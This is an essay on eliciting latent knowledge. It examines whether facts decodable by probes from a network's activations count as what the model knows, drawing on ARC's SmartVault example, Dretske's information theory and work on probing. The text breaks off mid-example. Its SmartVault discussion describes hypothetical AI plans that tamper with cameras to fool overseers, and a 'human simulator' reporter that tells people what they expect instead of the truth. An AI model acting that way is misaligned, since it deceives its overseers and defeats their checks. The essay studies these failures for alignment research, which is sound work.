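# Information in a model's activations and what the model knows: the problem for eliciting latent knowledge

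## Eliciting latent knowledge and the claim that information is enough

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report facts that it has worked out but its overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions, described the problem in a December 2021 report. People train AI systems partly by judging their results, and they can reward only what they can see. Suppose a system finds a plan whose result looks good but is bad, and its internal computation reflects the difference. Its overseers would want the system to tell them plainly how the result differs from what they see.

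Much of the experimental work since 2021 tries to read facts directly from a neural network's activations, and calls the result the network's knowledge. This is a substantial claim about knowledge, and it is far from obviously true.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem through an imagined building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room on a camera but cannot operate the building's machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it instead. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted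 video the second model rates highly.

This arrangement rewards plans for how their predicted video looks. A sequence of actions too complicated for any person to follow might swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted video would be as reassuring as if the diamond were safe. Adding cameras helps only until some plan fools all of them. But Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since it could hardly predict a picture of a diamond where there is none without inferring that someone has tampered with the camera. They therefore propose attaching a reporter, a component that takes the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and outputs an answer.

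The reporter has to learn from examples, and people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. The hope is that a reporter trained on easy cases will also answer correctly in hard ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's own model of the world. If the predictor represents what occupies each position in space, for instance, the direct translator finds the position that holds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the action sequence and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer without using the predictor's model of the world.

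Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Take 1,000 plans and ask of each whether the diamond will still be in the vault.

| Plans | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | diamond safe | diamond | yes | yes |
| 60 | open theft | no diamond | no | no |
| 40 | hidden theft | diamond | no | yes |

If the predictor has every case right, so does the direct translator. The human simulator is right on 960 plans out of 1,000, or 96%, which sounds respectable until one looks at where the errors fall. All 40 are hidden thefts, and those are the only plans for which the owner needed a reporter, because the camera settles the other 960. (A reporter that ignored everything and always answered "yes" would score 90%.)

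Labels from human observers cannot make training favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If careful labellers answer only for the 960 plans where the video is accurate, both reporters agree with every label. They therefore have the same loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce, and nothing guarantees which one training will find. If the labellers instead watch all 1,000 videos and trust what they see, they mark the 40 hidden thefts "yes". The human simulator then matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 960, so training penalises the direct translator for its correct answers about the 40 thefts.

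An obvious remedy is to get true labels for some hidden thefts, for example by having a person plan the tampering and then label the result. Christiano and colleagues consider this and find a counterexample. A bad reporter could make the best inferences that any human could make from the video and the actions, checking for every trick a human planner might devise. It would pass the new training but still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could help the planners understand more tricks, but not all of them. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training models under varying degrees of oversight, still introduces ELK with the same two reporters.

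### Activations and probes

A direct translator needs something to translate. Many experiments therefore leave the question-answering reporter aside and look inside the network for the fact itself.

A neural network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations, which change from one input to the next. In a language model, each word or piece of a word in the text has its own list of activations at every layer, often thousands of numbers long. We can think of such a list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of activations, and inputs differ in how far along it they lie.

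A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. The commonest kind is the linear probe, which computes

ŷ = g(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights that the probe learns, b a constant, and g a function that turns the total into a prediction. If h is (0.5, −2, 1), w is (2, 1, 3) and b is zero, the total is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, and a probe that reads positive totals as "yes" answers yes. The weights w pick out a direction, and the probe measures how far along it the input lies.

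*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a simple test of whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about the language of its input. One feeds in English and French text, records the layer's activations, and trains a probe to tell the two languages apart. If the information were missing, the probe's error would stay high. Even there, carrying information is only one condition on representing something, because the system must also be able to exploit that information.

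Information is decodable when some probe of a stated kind can recover it from the activations better than chance. In the SmartVault, a probe has to beat 90% accuracy, since always answering "yes" achieves that much. But a probe that detected only whether the predicted video contains a diamond would score 96%, the same as the human simulator, and would be just as useless. The informative test is whether a probe can tell the 40 thefts from the 900 safe outcomes among the 940 plans whose videos show a diamond.

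In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that success on such a test shows that the information is present, but not that the network depends on it. A layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and a probe can pick up a feature that only correlates with the property of interest.

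### The sufficiency claim

Knowing something ordinarily takes more than having access to information about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, the traditional conditions for a person to know p are that p is true, that the person believes p, and that the person is justified in believing it. Philosophers have long argued over the third condition and over whether the three together are enough, but the first two matter most here. If the diamond is gone, nobody knows that it is in the vault, however good the video is. A guard who carries an unread report of the theft in a coat pocket has the information but doesn't know about the theft, because the guard lacks the belief that it happened.

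The sufficiency claim, as used here, is that if the truth about p is decodable from a model's activations, the model knows p, where p is a proposition such as "the diamond is in the vault after this plan". The claim denies that a model can be in the guard's position with respect to its own activations. More precisely, it is relative to a kind of probe and a set of inputs for which p is sometimes true and sometimes false. If a probe of that kind can tell the true cases from the false ones on inputs it did not train on, then the model knows p where p is true, and knows that p is false where it is false.

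Decodability is a statistic over many inputs, while knowledge concerns one fact at a time. A probe that catches 30 of the 40 hidden thefts beats chance, but it would be odd to conclude that the predictor knows about all 40. The claim that information is enough for knowledge is most plausible for probes that are almost never wrong, and it deserves testing in that form. Even then, it assumes that having the information is sufficient for belief. The philosopher Fred Dretske required more than information for belief, even though he held that a signal carries the information that p only if it makes p certain given what the receiver already knows.

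Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with the sufficiency claim. One is that being able to decode p from a model's activations is evidence that the model knows p. This is reasonable to the extent that probes succeed more often on models that know p than on models that don't. If probes could decode nearly any property of nearly any input, their success would be weak evidence.

On the other reading, decodability is necessary for knowledge, so a model that knows p must have p decodable somewhere. This holds only if we allow a broad enough range of probes. A fact that guides a network's output on some input has to make a difference to its activations, but a particular probe may not detect that difference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a language model's eventual answer to a multiple-choice question from activations partway through its written reasoning.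 Linear probes on the activations at a single position did little better than chance, while probes that pooled activations across many positions succeeded. Anyone who had tried only the linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the information was missing. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

### Who speaks as if the claim held

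Few researchers assert the sufficiency claim outright, and it is mostly implied by their vocabulary. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe their method for finding a truth-like direction without labels as a step "toward discovering what language models know, distinct from what they say". They cautiously put "beliefs" and "knowledge" in quotation marks when they introduce them. But in discussing limitations, they write that a direction separating true inputs from false ones requires a model that can evaluate the truth of an input and actively does so. Taken literally, this means that finding such a direction shows that the model evaluated the truth, which is close to the sufficiency claim.

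Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, restate ELK as a search for patterns in activations that robustly track the true state of the world. They report that linear probes recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes ELK similarly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the project page of EleutherAI, the group behind the "quirky" experiments, moves within a few sentences from models' beliefs to the information encoded in them and then to their knowledge. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a linear probe classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from one layer of a small model. It concludes that the model is determining the truth of a statement by its middle layers, whereas the experiment shows that a classifier can do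 so from the model's activations.

Boppana and colleagues also speak of a model's "internal belief", and say that it internally knows its final answer long before its written reasoning reveals one. They have better grounds than most, because they tested the model's behaviour as well as probing it, and behaviour is a familiar reason for ascribing belief. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. On the easier of their two question sets, these forced answers already predicted the final answer with high accuracy near the start of the reasoning. But the probe predicts the model's own eventual answer, which may be wrong. The result therefore bears on what the model believes about the question, and does not by itself show that the model knows the answer.

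In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating this claim explicitly. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring function, which is any procedure that uses the model to rate possible answers. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, and the degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A correct answer that outranks three of four rivals earns 0.75, and perfect knowledge is 1. The scoring function can use only the model's output probabilities, or it can be a linear probe on the model's activations. Across about 1,700 questions and three language models, knowledge measured with the probe was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than knowledge measured with the best output-based score. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even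 though the model had failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can "internally know an answer perfectly" and never say it.

They offer this as one possible definition, chosen because it comes with a clear procedure, and they require that the probe not have been trained on the fact in question. A probe that has never seen the fact can hardly have memorised it, so something in the activations must favour the right answer. But the definition doesn't require the model to believe that answer. The probe does the ranking, and if the model never gives the answer itself, there is little other evidence that it accepts it.

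ARC's report, from which most of this work takes its name for the problem, does not claim that information is enough for knowledge. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they first apply it to the predictor, and they justify the word by the predictor's success at foreseeing what the camera will show. They say they have no formal definition of knowledge, and one of their informal criteria is that the feature tracking the fact should help the model do its task well. They do imagine researchers finding a single neuron that represents the predictor's "beliefs" about the diamond and simply looking at it, but they call that a very simple case. In the hard cases, a familiar concept like "diamond" is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself, and they warn that a reporter can then easily make up the structure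 its evaluators are looking for.

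## What it takes for an activation to carry information

Saying that a model's activations carry information about a fact can mean either that the fact is certain given the activations or only that the activations change its probability. Decoding the fact better than chance shows only the second. Dretske, who wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information, required certainty.

### Dretske's definition

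Dretske developed his theory in a 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As Dretske (1983) restates it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing the information is about, F is a property, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability of fuel, given its reading, is exactly 1. In the SmartVault, s is the vault and F is the property of containing the diamond. The signal could be the camera picture, the predictor's activations or the output of a probe.

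Under this definition, information cannot be false. A state that makes it certain that the diamond is in the vault cannot occur when the vault is empty. Dretske says that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

The term k stands for what the receiver already knows. For example, someone who learns that an opponent's knight is not on one square also learns where it is, if they already know that other pieces occupy every other square it could have reached. Dretske thought one could eventually eliminate k by applying the definition again to the signals that this knowledge came from, but Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, knows of nobody who has explained how to do this. The term is also awkward for a neural network, because putting facts into k assumes that the model knows them, and the sufficiency claim is about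 whether models know things. It is safer to leave k empty and look only at how the activations depend on the world.

That dependence has to be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature of another, even if both rooms happen to be at 72°F, because it would read the same if the other room were colder. Suppose that in some sample of plans, every hidden theft happens at night and every safe outcome happens by day, and that one of the predictor's activations tracks how dark the room is. A probe on that activation could separate the thefts from the safe outcomes perfectly in this sample. But a theft could also happen by day, so the activation does not carry the information that the diamond is gone.

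A single signal also carries many pieces of information. A signal that carries the information that a thing is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Likewise, an activation that carried the information that the diamond is in the vault would also carry the information that the vault contains carbon. So an activation can carry the information that p even if p is not the fact the model has singled out. Dretske calls singling out one piece of information and dropping the rest "digitalization", and he ties belief to it.

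If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Dretske calls this the xerox principle, and by it information about the vault could reach a probe through many layers of activations. The chain need not follow cause and effect. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, imagines an observer who shouts "Hurrah!" exactly when a coin lands heads. The shout carries information about the coin, but the coin also carries information about the shout it causes. The SmartVault's predictor runs before anyone acts, so the diamond's later location cannot cause the activations. But both depend on the state of the room and the planned actions, and that can be enough for the activations to carry information about the location.

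A literal probability of 1 looks unattainable, since the spring in a gauge could always break. Dretske answers that people compute such probabilities against a background they treat as fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. A remote chance that a sound spring goes slack doesn't count against the gauge, much as a few specks of dust don't stop a room from being empty. He admits that what to hold fixed is partly a choice. Scarantino thinks this still excludes too many signals. Even if we treat a doorbell's wiring as fixed, children sometimes ring and run away, so the ring doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door. Chater concludes more broadly that the information a signal carries is always relative to the possibilities one has decided to admit.

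Researchers make a decision of this kind whenever they choose a test set. Relative to the 960 SmartVault plans whose videos are accurate, a video showing the diamond carries the information that the diamond is there. Once the 40 plans with hidden thefts are included, it doesn't. An owner who treated the camera's accuracy as a channel condition would be ruling out by assumption the danger that the reporter is meant to detect.

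### Why Dretske insisted on certainty

Over all 1,000 plans, 940 produce a picture of the diamond, and the diamond is really there in 900 of those, or about 96%. On Dretske's definition, the picture therefore does not carry the information that the diamond is there, even in the 900 cases where it is. A picture of an empty pedestal does carry the information that the diamond is gone, because it occurs only in the 60 open thefts.

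Lowering the bar to 95% would let both pictures count, but Dretske has three arguments against any such threshold. The first involves two vaults with independent risks, each with a camera that shows its stone in place. Each picture makes it 95.7% likely that its own stone is there, but the probability that both are there is only 91.7%. With a bar of 95%, the owner would have the information that the first stone is safe and the information that the second is safe, but not the information that both are, which Dretske finds unacceptable.

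His second argument is that a threshold breaks the xerox principle. If C makes B 96% likely and B makes A 96% likely, C may make A only about 92% likely. With a threshold of 95%, C would then carry the information that B, and B would carry the information that A, but C would not carry the information that A.

The third argument concerns the connection between information and knowledge. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who has only the bag's contents to go on can't know that the ball is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is red. Even a much higher probability can fall short of knowledge. Before the draw in a fair lottery with a million tickets, the holder of a losing ticket has overwhelming grounds to expect it to lose but doesn't know that it will.

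Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, rejects the first two arguments. He replies that it is an ordinary fact about probability that a conclusion resting on several uncertain premises is less certain than any one of them. He adds that people who rely on copies expect some errors. His main objection is that the condition fits only an idealised world. A Geiger counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, but it would be absurd to say an experiment that uses one conveys no information.

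This argument is persuasive about the ordinary word "information", but it does not answer the example of the bag of balls. Suppes says the information he has in mind supports partial beliefs, which fall short of what Dretske would call knowledge. The sufficiency claim is about knowledge, and an owner looking at a reassuring picture is in the same position as someone who has drawn a ball from a bag of 900 red balls and 40 white ones.

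Dretske saw the appeal of the opposing view. In *Epistemology and Information*, he considers a memo that is 99% reliable, then 99.99%, and grants that refusing ever to say its reader knows what it reports looks like scepticism. One response he describes is to let the standard for knowledge vary with the stakes. That would not lower the standard much for a reporter, whose purpose is to catch the cases where a mistake would be disastrous.

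### Mutual information

The looser measure comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise at its outcomes, where an outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. *Representation in large language models* counts an internal state Y as carrying information about a feature X whenever their mutual information, H(X) − H(X | Y), is above zero. This condition is very easy to meet, so the account requires more than exploitable information for representation. Exploiting the information must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

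The diamond in the vault has a 90% chance of being safe, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the camera shows an empty pedestal, no uncertainty remains. If it shows a diamond, which happens in 94% of plans, 0.25 bits remain, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.24 bits. The camera image therefore carries about 0.23 bits of information about whether the diamond is safe, roughly half of the original uncertainty.

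But most of this average comes from the 60 open thefts, which contribute 0.20 of the 0.23 bits. The owner needs information about the 940 plans whose videos show a diamond. Among those plans, the picture never varies in the relevant respect, so it shares zero bits with the diamond's location.

Dretske makes a similar point about averages. In his example, eight employees draw lots to choose one of themselves for an unpleasant job, then send the name to their employer in a memo. If the lot falls on Barbara, who is in poor health, they will write "Herman" instead. The choice generates 3 bits of information, and the memos transmit 2.75 on average. But a memo that reads "Nancy" identifies exactly who was chosen, while one that reads "Herman" could mean either Herman or Barbara.

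In 1981 Dretske judged each signal separately, so the "Nancy" memo carried the information about Nancy whatever was wrong with the other memos. He later described an opposing view, on which nobody can learn from a channel that sometimes misleads them without their knowing it, but he left the question open there. The choice between these views affects how we should read probes. A linear probe that is wrong 5% of the time may never be wrong when its total is far from zero. If we judge each reading separately, those extreme readings could carry information in Dretske's sense. On the opposing view, someone who trusts every reading alike would learn nothing even from the reliable ones.

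Dretske also proposed a mistaken formula for the amount of information in a single signal. It subtracts the uncertainty that the signal leaves from the surprise of an outcome. Scarantino points out that this uncertainty is an average over all outcomes, so the result does not track how the signal bears on any particular one. For the camera's picture of a diamond, the formula gives about 3.1 bits about theft, which the picture makes less likely, and about −0.1 bits about safety, which it makes more likely. Chater finds only a tenuous connection between Dretske's account and information theory, and *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* finds no legitimate one. Support for Dretske's definition therefore has to come from the three arguments for certainty, which don't use the formula.

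### What a 95%-accurate probe shows

Suppose a probe on the predictor's activations is correct for 95% of safe outcomes, 95% of open thefts and 95% of hidden thefts. Its readings compare with the camera's as follows.

| Signal | Plans | Diamond really there | Probability that it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shows a diamond | 940 | 900 | 95.7% |
| Camera shows no diamond | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Probe reads "safe" | 860 | 855 | 99.4% |
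| Probe reads "gone" | 140 | 45 | 32.1% |

The camera is slightly more accurate than the probe (96% against 95%), but the probe has more mutual information with the diamond's location (0.30 bits against 0.23). Among the 940 plans with reassuring videos, the camera provides no information about the location, while the probe still provides about 0.14 bits. When the probe reads "gone" in one of those plans, the probability of a theft rises from 4% to 46%.

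On Dretske's definition, however, neither of the probe's readings carries information about whether the diamond is there, because each occurs both with the diamond and without it. The camera does better, because at least its image of an empty pedestal is conclusive evidence that the diamond is gone.

The activations may carry more information about the diamond than the probe's reading does, because the probe computes its reading from them and may do it badly. The reading's mutual information with the diamond is therefore a lower limit on that of the activations. How much of the rest a simple decoder can exploit is a separate question, about usable information. The activations might even carry the information that the diamond is there, in Dretske's sense, while the probe makes mistakes. A perfect test score wouldn't prove that they do. A probe that misses 7% of hidden thefts would still catch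 all 40 in a test about one time in twenty. To conclude that the diamond's presence has a probability of 1 given the activations, one also needs a reason to think that the activations could not have been as they were with the diamond gone.

### Accounts that ask only for a change in probability

Several philosophers have kept Dretske's project of explaining mental content through information but dropped the demand for certainty. In 2010, Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal's content is how it changes the probabilities of the possible states of the world. He measures the change for each state as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the signal to its probability before. When the camera shows the diamond, the value is +0.09 bits for "safe" and −1.23 bits for "stolen".

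Scarantino objects that such a list leaves out the resulting probabilities, which are what a receiver most wants to know. Dretske's definition conflates whether a signal changes the probability of a state with how probable the state is afterwards. Scarantino separates the two, and a full statement of the content gives both. In the vault, the picture raises the probability of safety slightly, to 95.7%, and more than halves the probability of theft, to 4.3%.

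Nicholas Shea, whose work *Representation in large language models* draws on, also requires only a correlation, but one that holds for a single underlying reason across the range of cases in which the system operates. This keeps part of Dretske's ban on coincidence. If the thefts in a sample merely happened to occur at night, an activation that tracked darkness would not carry information about theft, because there would be no reason for the correlation to hold in new cases.

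These accounts fit real signals much better than Dretske's does, because alarm calls, frowns and tracks in the snow all shift probabilities without making anything certain. But they give up, among other things, the requirement that information be true. During a hidden theft, the camera's picture still raises the probability that the diamond is safe, so it carries positive information about something false. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) argue in *Information Without Truth* for dropping the truth requirement outright.

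Dropping the requirement of certainty also does not automatically allow for error of the kind found in belief. According to Skyrms, a signal expresses the proposition that the world is in one of the states the signal has not ruled out. For the camera's diamond, that proposition is "safe or secretly stolen", which is true in all 940 cases. Birch argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that Skyrms's account therefore has trouble with misrepresentation, and proposes a version amended to allow for it.

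Scarantino acknowledges that his own account also gives up Dretske's reduction of knowledge to information. Information in his sense usually leaves some uncertainty, so a belief that it causes need not be knowledge. It is also relative to the background data of possible receivers, whereas Dretske wanted information to exist whether or not anyone could use it. Scarantino argues that no single theory can do everything Dretske wanted.

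This is a serious difficulty for the sufficiency claim. A successful probe shows that activations carry information in the weak sense, but such information doesn't amount to knowledge even when it causes a belief. Information in Dretske's sense is strong enough to support knowledge, but a probe's score cannot establish that activations carry it.

### States of the world and the truth of sentences

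Most truth-probing experiments also differ from the SmartVault problem in what changes between inputs. In the SmartVault, the question is always whether the diamond is in the vault after a plan is carried out, and the state of the world varies. Most truth-probing experiments instead vary the sentence while the world stays the same. A researcher gives a language model sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and trains a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the finding as directions that predict the truth of sentences.

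If such a probe is perfect on a test set with equal numbers of true and false sentences, the activations share one bit of information with the variable "this sentence is true". They share no information with the variable "Paris is in France", because it has the same value throughout the experiment. Its entropy is therefore zero, and mutual information can't exceed entropy.

Whether an activation carries information in Dretske's sense depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. It isn't enough that anyone who understands the sentence and trusts the probe can conclude that Paris is in France. If Paris had been in Spain, the model would have learned from different texts and ended up with different weights. Its activations can depend on where Paris is only through this training history, which an experiment on one finished model never varies. Even a perfect connection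 of this kind could leave the model like the guard with the unread report. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical study of belief in these systems, also raises this possibility.

Necessary truths cause more trouble, because their probability is 1 before any signal arrives. Dretske's definition requires a probability below 1 without the signal, so nothing can carry the information that 3 is the cube root of 27. If we instead require only that a receiver get as many bits as the fact generates, any signal will do, because the fact generates zero bits. Dretske's example is Bubba, the village idiot, whose word would then be enough to inform us of a mathematical truth. Requiring only that the signal change the probability doesn't help either, since no signal can change a probability that must be 1.

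Facts that hold by natural law raise the same problem. The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* objects that it is plainly informative to learn that the morning star is the evening star. It suggests requiring that the receiver cannot already derive the fact, instead of requiring that the fact's probability be below 1. This change alone is too permissive, because a necessary truth has probability 1 given any signal, so every signal would carry every theorem the receiver had not yet derived. The commentary also considers requiring that the receiver be able to infer the fact from the signal and what they already have.

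Dretske mentions three ways to avoid this problem. One is to treat probabilities as degrees of confidence, which makes knowledge depend on who is judging. Another is to assess an informant over everything they might say on all manner of topics, so that Bubba's unreliability elsewhere counts against him on cube roots. The third, which Dretske chose, is to limit the theory to contingent facts. His 1983 summary restricts it further, to perceptual knowledge, such as seeing that the thing in front of one is blue or moving. The restricted theory comes fairly close to covering a reporter for the SmartVault, but not a language model's grasp of arithmetic or geography.

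The second option is the natural choice for truth probes, since researchers already score them over a range of statements and treat the score as a measure of how much to trust each answer. But the choice of statements then matters a great deal, as does anything else that can change the probe's output. Schouten and colleagues put related sentences before the one being judged and found that probes often responded even to context that should not have affected whether that sentence was true.

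Some experiments do vary the world, so that p is true for some inputs and false for others. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello, whose activations came to represent the state of the board. That state changes from game to game, as the diamond's location changes from plan to plan. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), a language model reads a text that begins by listing the contents of several beakers. For each beaker, a probe uses the activations on the words that gave that beaker's starting contents to pick its final contents from all the possibilities.

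A probe that responded only to how plausible a sentence sounds might separate true statements about geography from false ones very well. But in the SmartVault the sentence would always be "the diamond is in the vault", which sounds equally plausible after every plan, so the probe would produce the same output 1,000 times, whatever had happened to the diamond.

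## Why decodable information is easy to find

Computing a fact from an input adds no mutual information, because the input already contains all the information about the fact that the result does. A successful probe may therefore show only that the fact could be recovered from the input.

### Activations as a copy of the input

Let X be the input to a trained network, A the activations at some layer, and W a fact about the world that varies from case to case. The network computes A from X, and the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then guarantees that

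I(W, A) ≤ I(W, X).

Anyone with the input and a copy of the network can compute the activations, so the activations contain no information about W that the input lacks. The weights reflect a great deal about the world, but they are the same for every input, so they cannot help distinguish one case from another. For example, if what happens to the diamond in the SmartVault depends on an accomplice, and neither the camera view nor the planned actions give any sign of one, no one can determine what happens to the diamond from any layer of the predictor.

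A prompt that asks for 17 × 23 already determines the answer, 391. If we measure information by what the activations determine, a model that does the multiplication has no more information about the product than one that only stores the question.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply the inequality to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They assume that BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences. One can then, in principle, recover the sentence from the activations, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, and the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues admit that this result is cynical, because it makes searching BERT's activations for grammatical information pointless if one only wants to know how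 much is there.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe can extract much less information than a model's activations contain. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. BERT's activations determine the word, so they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as its fastText vector does. Yet the BERT probe did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, and suggest that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much there is.

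Their assumption that different inputs have different activations is now a theorem for a large class of language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama. The theorem has several conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- Every component is a real-analytic function, which is a strong form of smoothness. Many common components qualify, but a function with a sharp corner does not.
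- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, any two different prompts produce different final activations at their last token, with probability 1. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw from a spread-out distribution has probability 0 of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that the probability of landing in such a set is still 0 after gradient descent.

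One can still force a collision, for instance by giving two words identical initial vectors. The proof also doesn't cover quantised models, whose weights are rounded to a few bits. But Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no collisions, and they found none after quantising some of the models. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's activations at a single layer without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

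So if a prompt determines a fact, the activations at its last token determine it too, and they carry that information even in Dretske's strict sense. This is also true of an untrained network, because the theorem covers the initial random weights. For example, if a prompt contains the product of two enormous primes, an untrained network's activations determine both primes. If we allowed probes of unlimited power, the sufficiency claim would imply that this network knows the factors.

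### The computer case

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, finds the same difficulty with physical objects. He wants a definition of knowledge that we could apply to the internals of an AI system without relying on its answers, which might be deceptive. One candidate is the mutual information between a region of space and its surroundings.

Flint imagines a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and stores the object's location. The mutual information between the computer and the container rises, as it should if mutual information measured knowledge. But photons bouncing off the object hit the computer's case as well as the camera, and they can excite electrons or break chemical bonds in the case. Over time the case also acquires high mutual information with the object's location, though it would be strange to say that the case knows where the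 object is. A second counterexample to equating the two is that everything has perfect mutual information with itself, so a rock would have perfect knowledge of itself. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information may be neither useful nor accessible.

His other attempts also fail. If he counts only information in digital form, a constantly recording video camera accumulates more knowledge than a person does. If he requires the information to guide action, an accurate coastline map that is lost before anyone uses it contains no knowledge.

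Several readers defended mutual information in the comments. One suggested keeping it as the most basic notion of knowledge and building richer notions from it. For example, information would be accessible relative to a goal if it made an object better at achieving that goal. Flint liked the simplicity but pointed out that one would then need to define goals. Another reader doubted that the case has the information at all, since unknown influences also leave marks on it and could scramble the record. That may well be true of a real computer case, but the argument hardly applies to a neural network, whose activations depend only on the input and the weights.

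A third reader was willing to say that a rock knows whatever a sufficiently fine examination of it would reveal. Flint replied that he would want to switch off a robot vacuum cleaner if it had unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. He would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed for that understanding.

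One can reasonably use a basic notion of knowledge on which the computer case knows things, but that notion makes the sufficiency claim true by definition and eliciting latent knowledge unnecessary. The SmartVault's owner can keep a copy of the camera view and the planned actions, which contain at least as much information about the diamond as the predictor's activations do. If having information were enough for knowledge, the owner would already know about every theft the predictor could detect.

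### Usable information

Accessibility is easier to define relative to a particular kind of decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an observation x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y of the thing to be predicted. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any permitted predictor can achieve,

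H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)],

and usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are of no use to a reader until someone decrypts them. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), a follow-up to the work on BERT, also limits how much data the decoder can learn from.

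Suppose, for example, that a trapdoor under the diamond has two switches and is open when exactly one of them is up. Let a and b be 1 when the corresponding switch is up and 0 when it is down, with all four combinations equally likely. The fact p, that the trapdoor is open, is the exclusive-or of a and b. If a layer's activations are a and b, they determine p and share 1 bit of mutual information with it.

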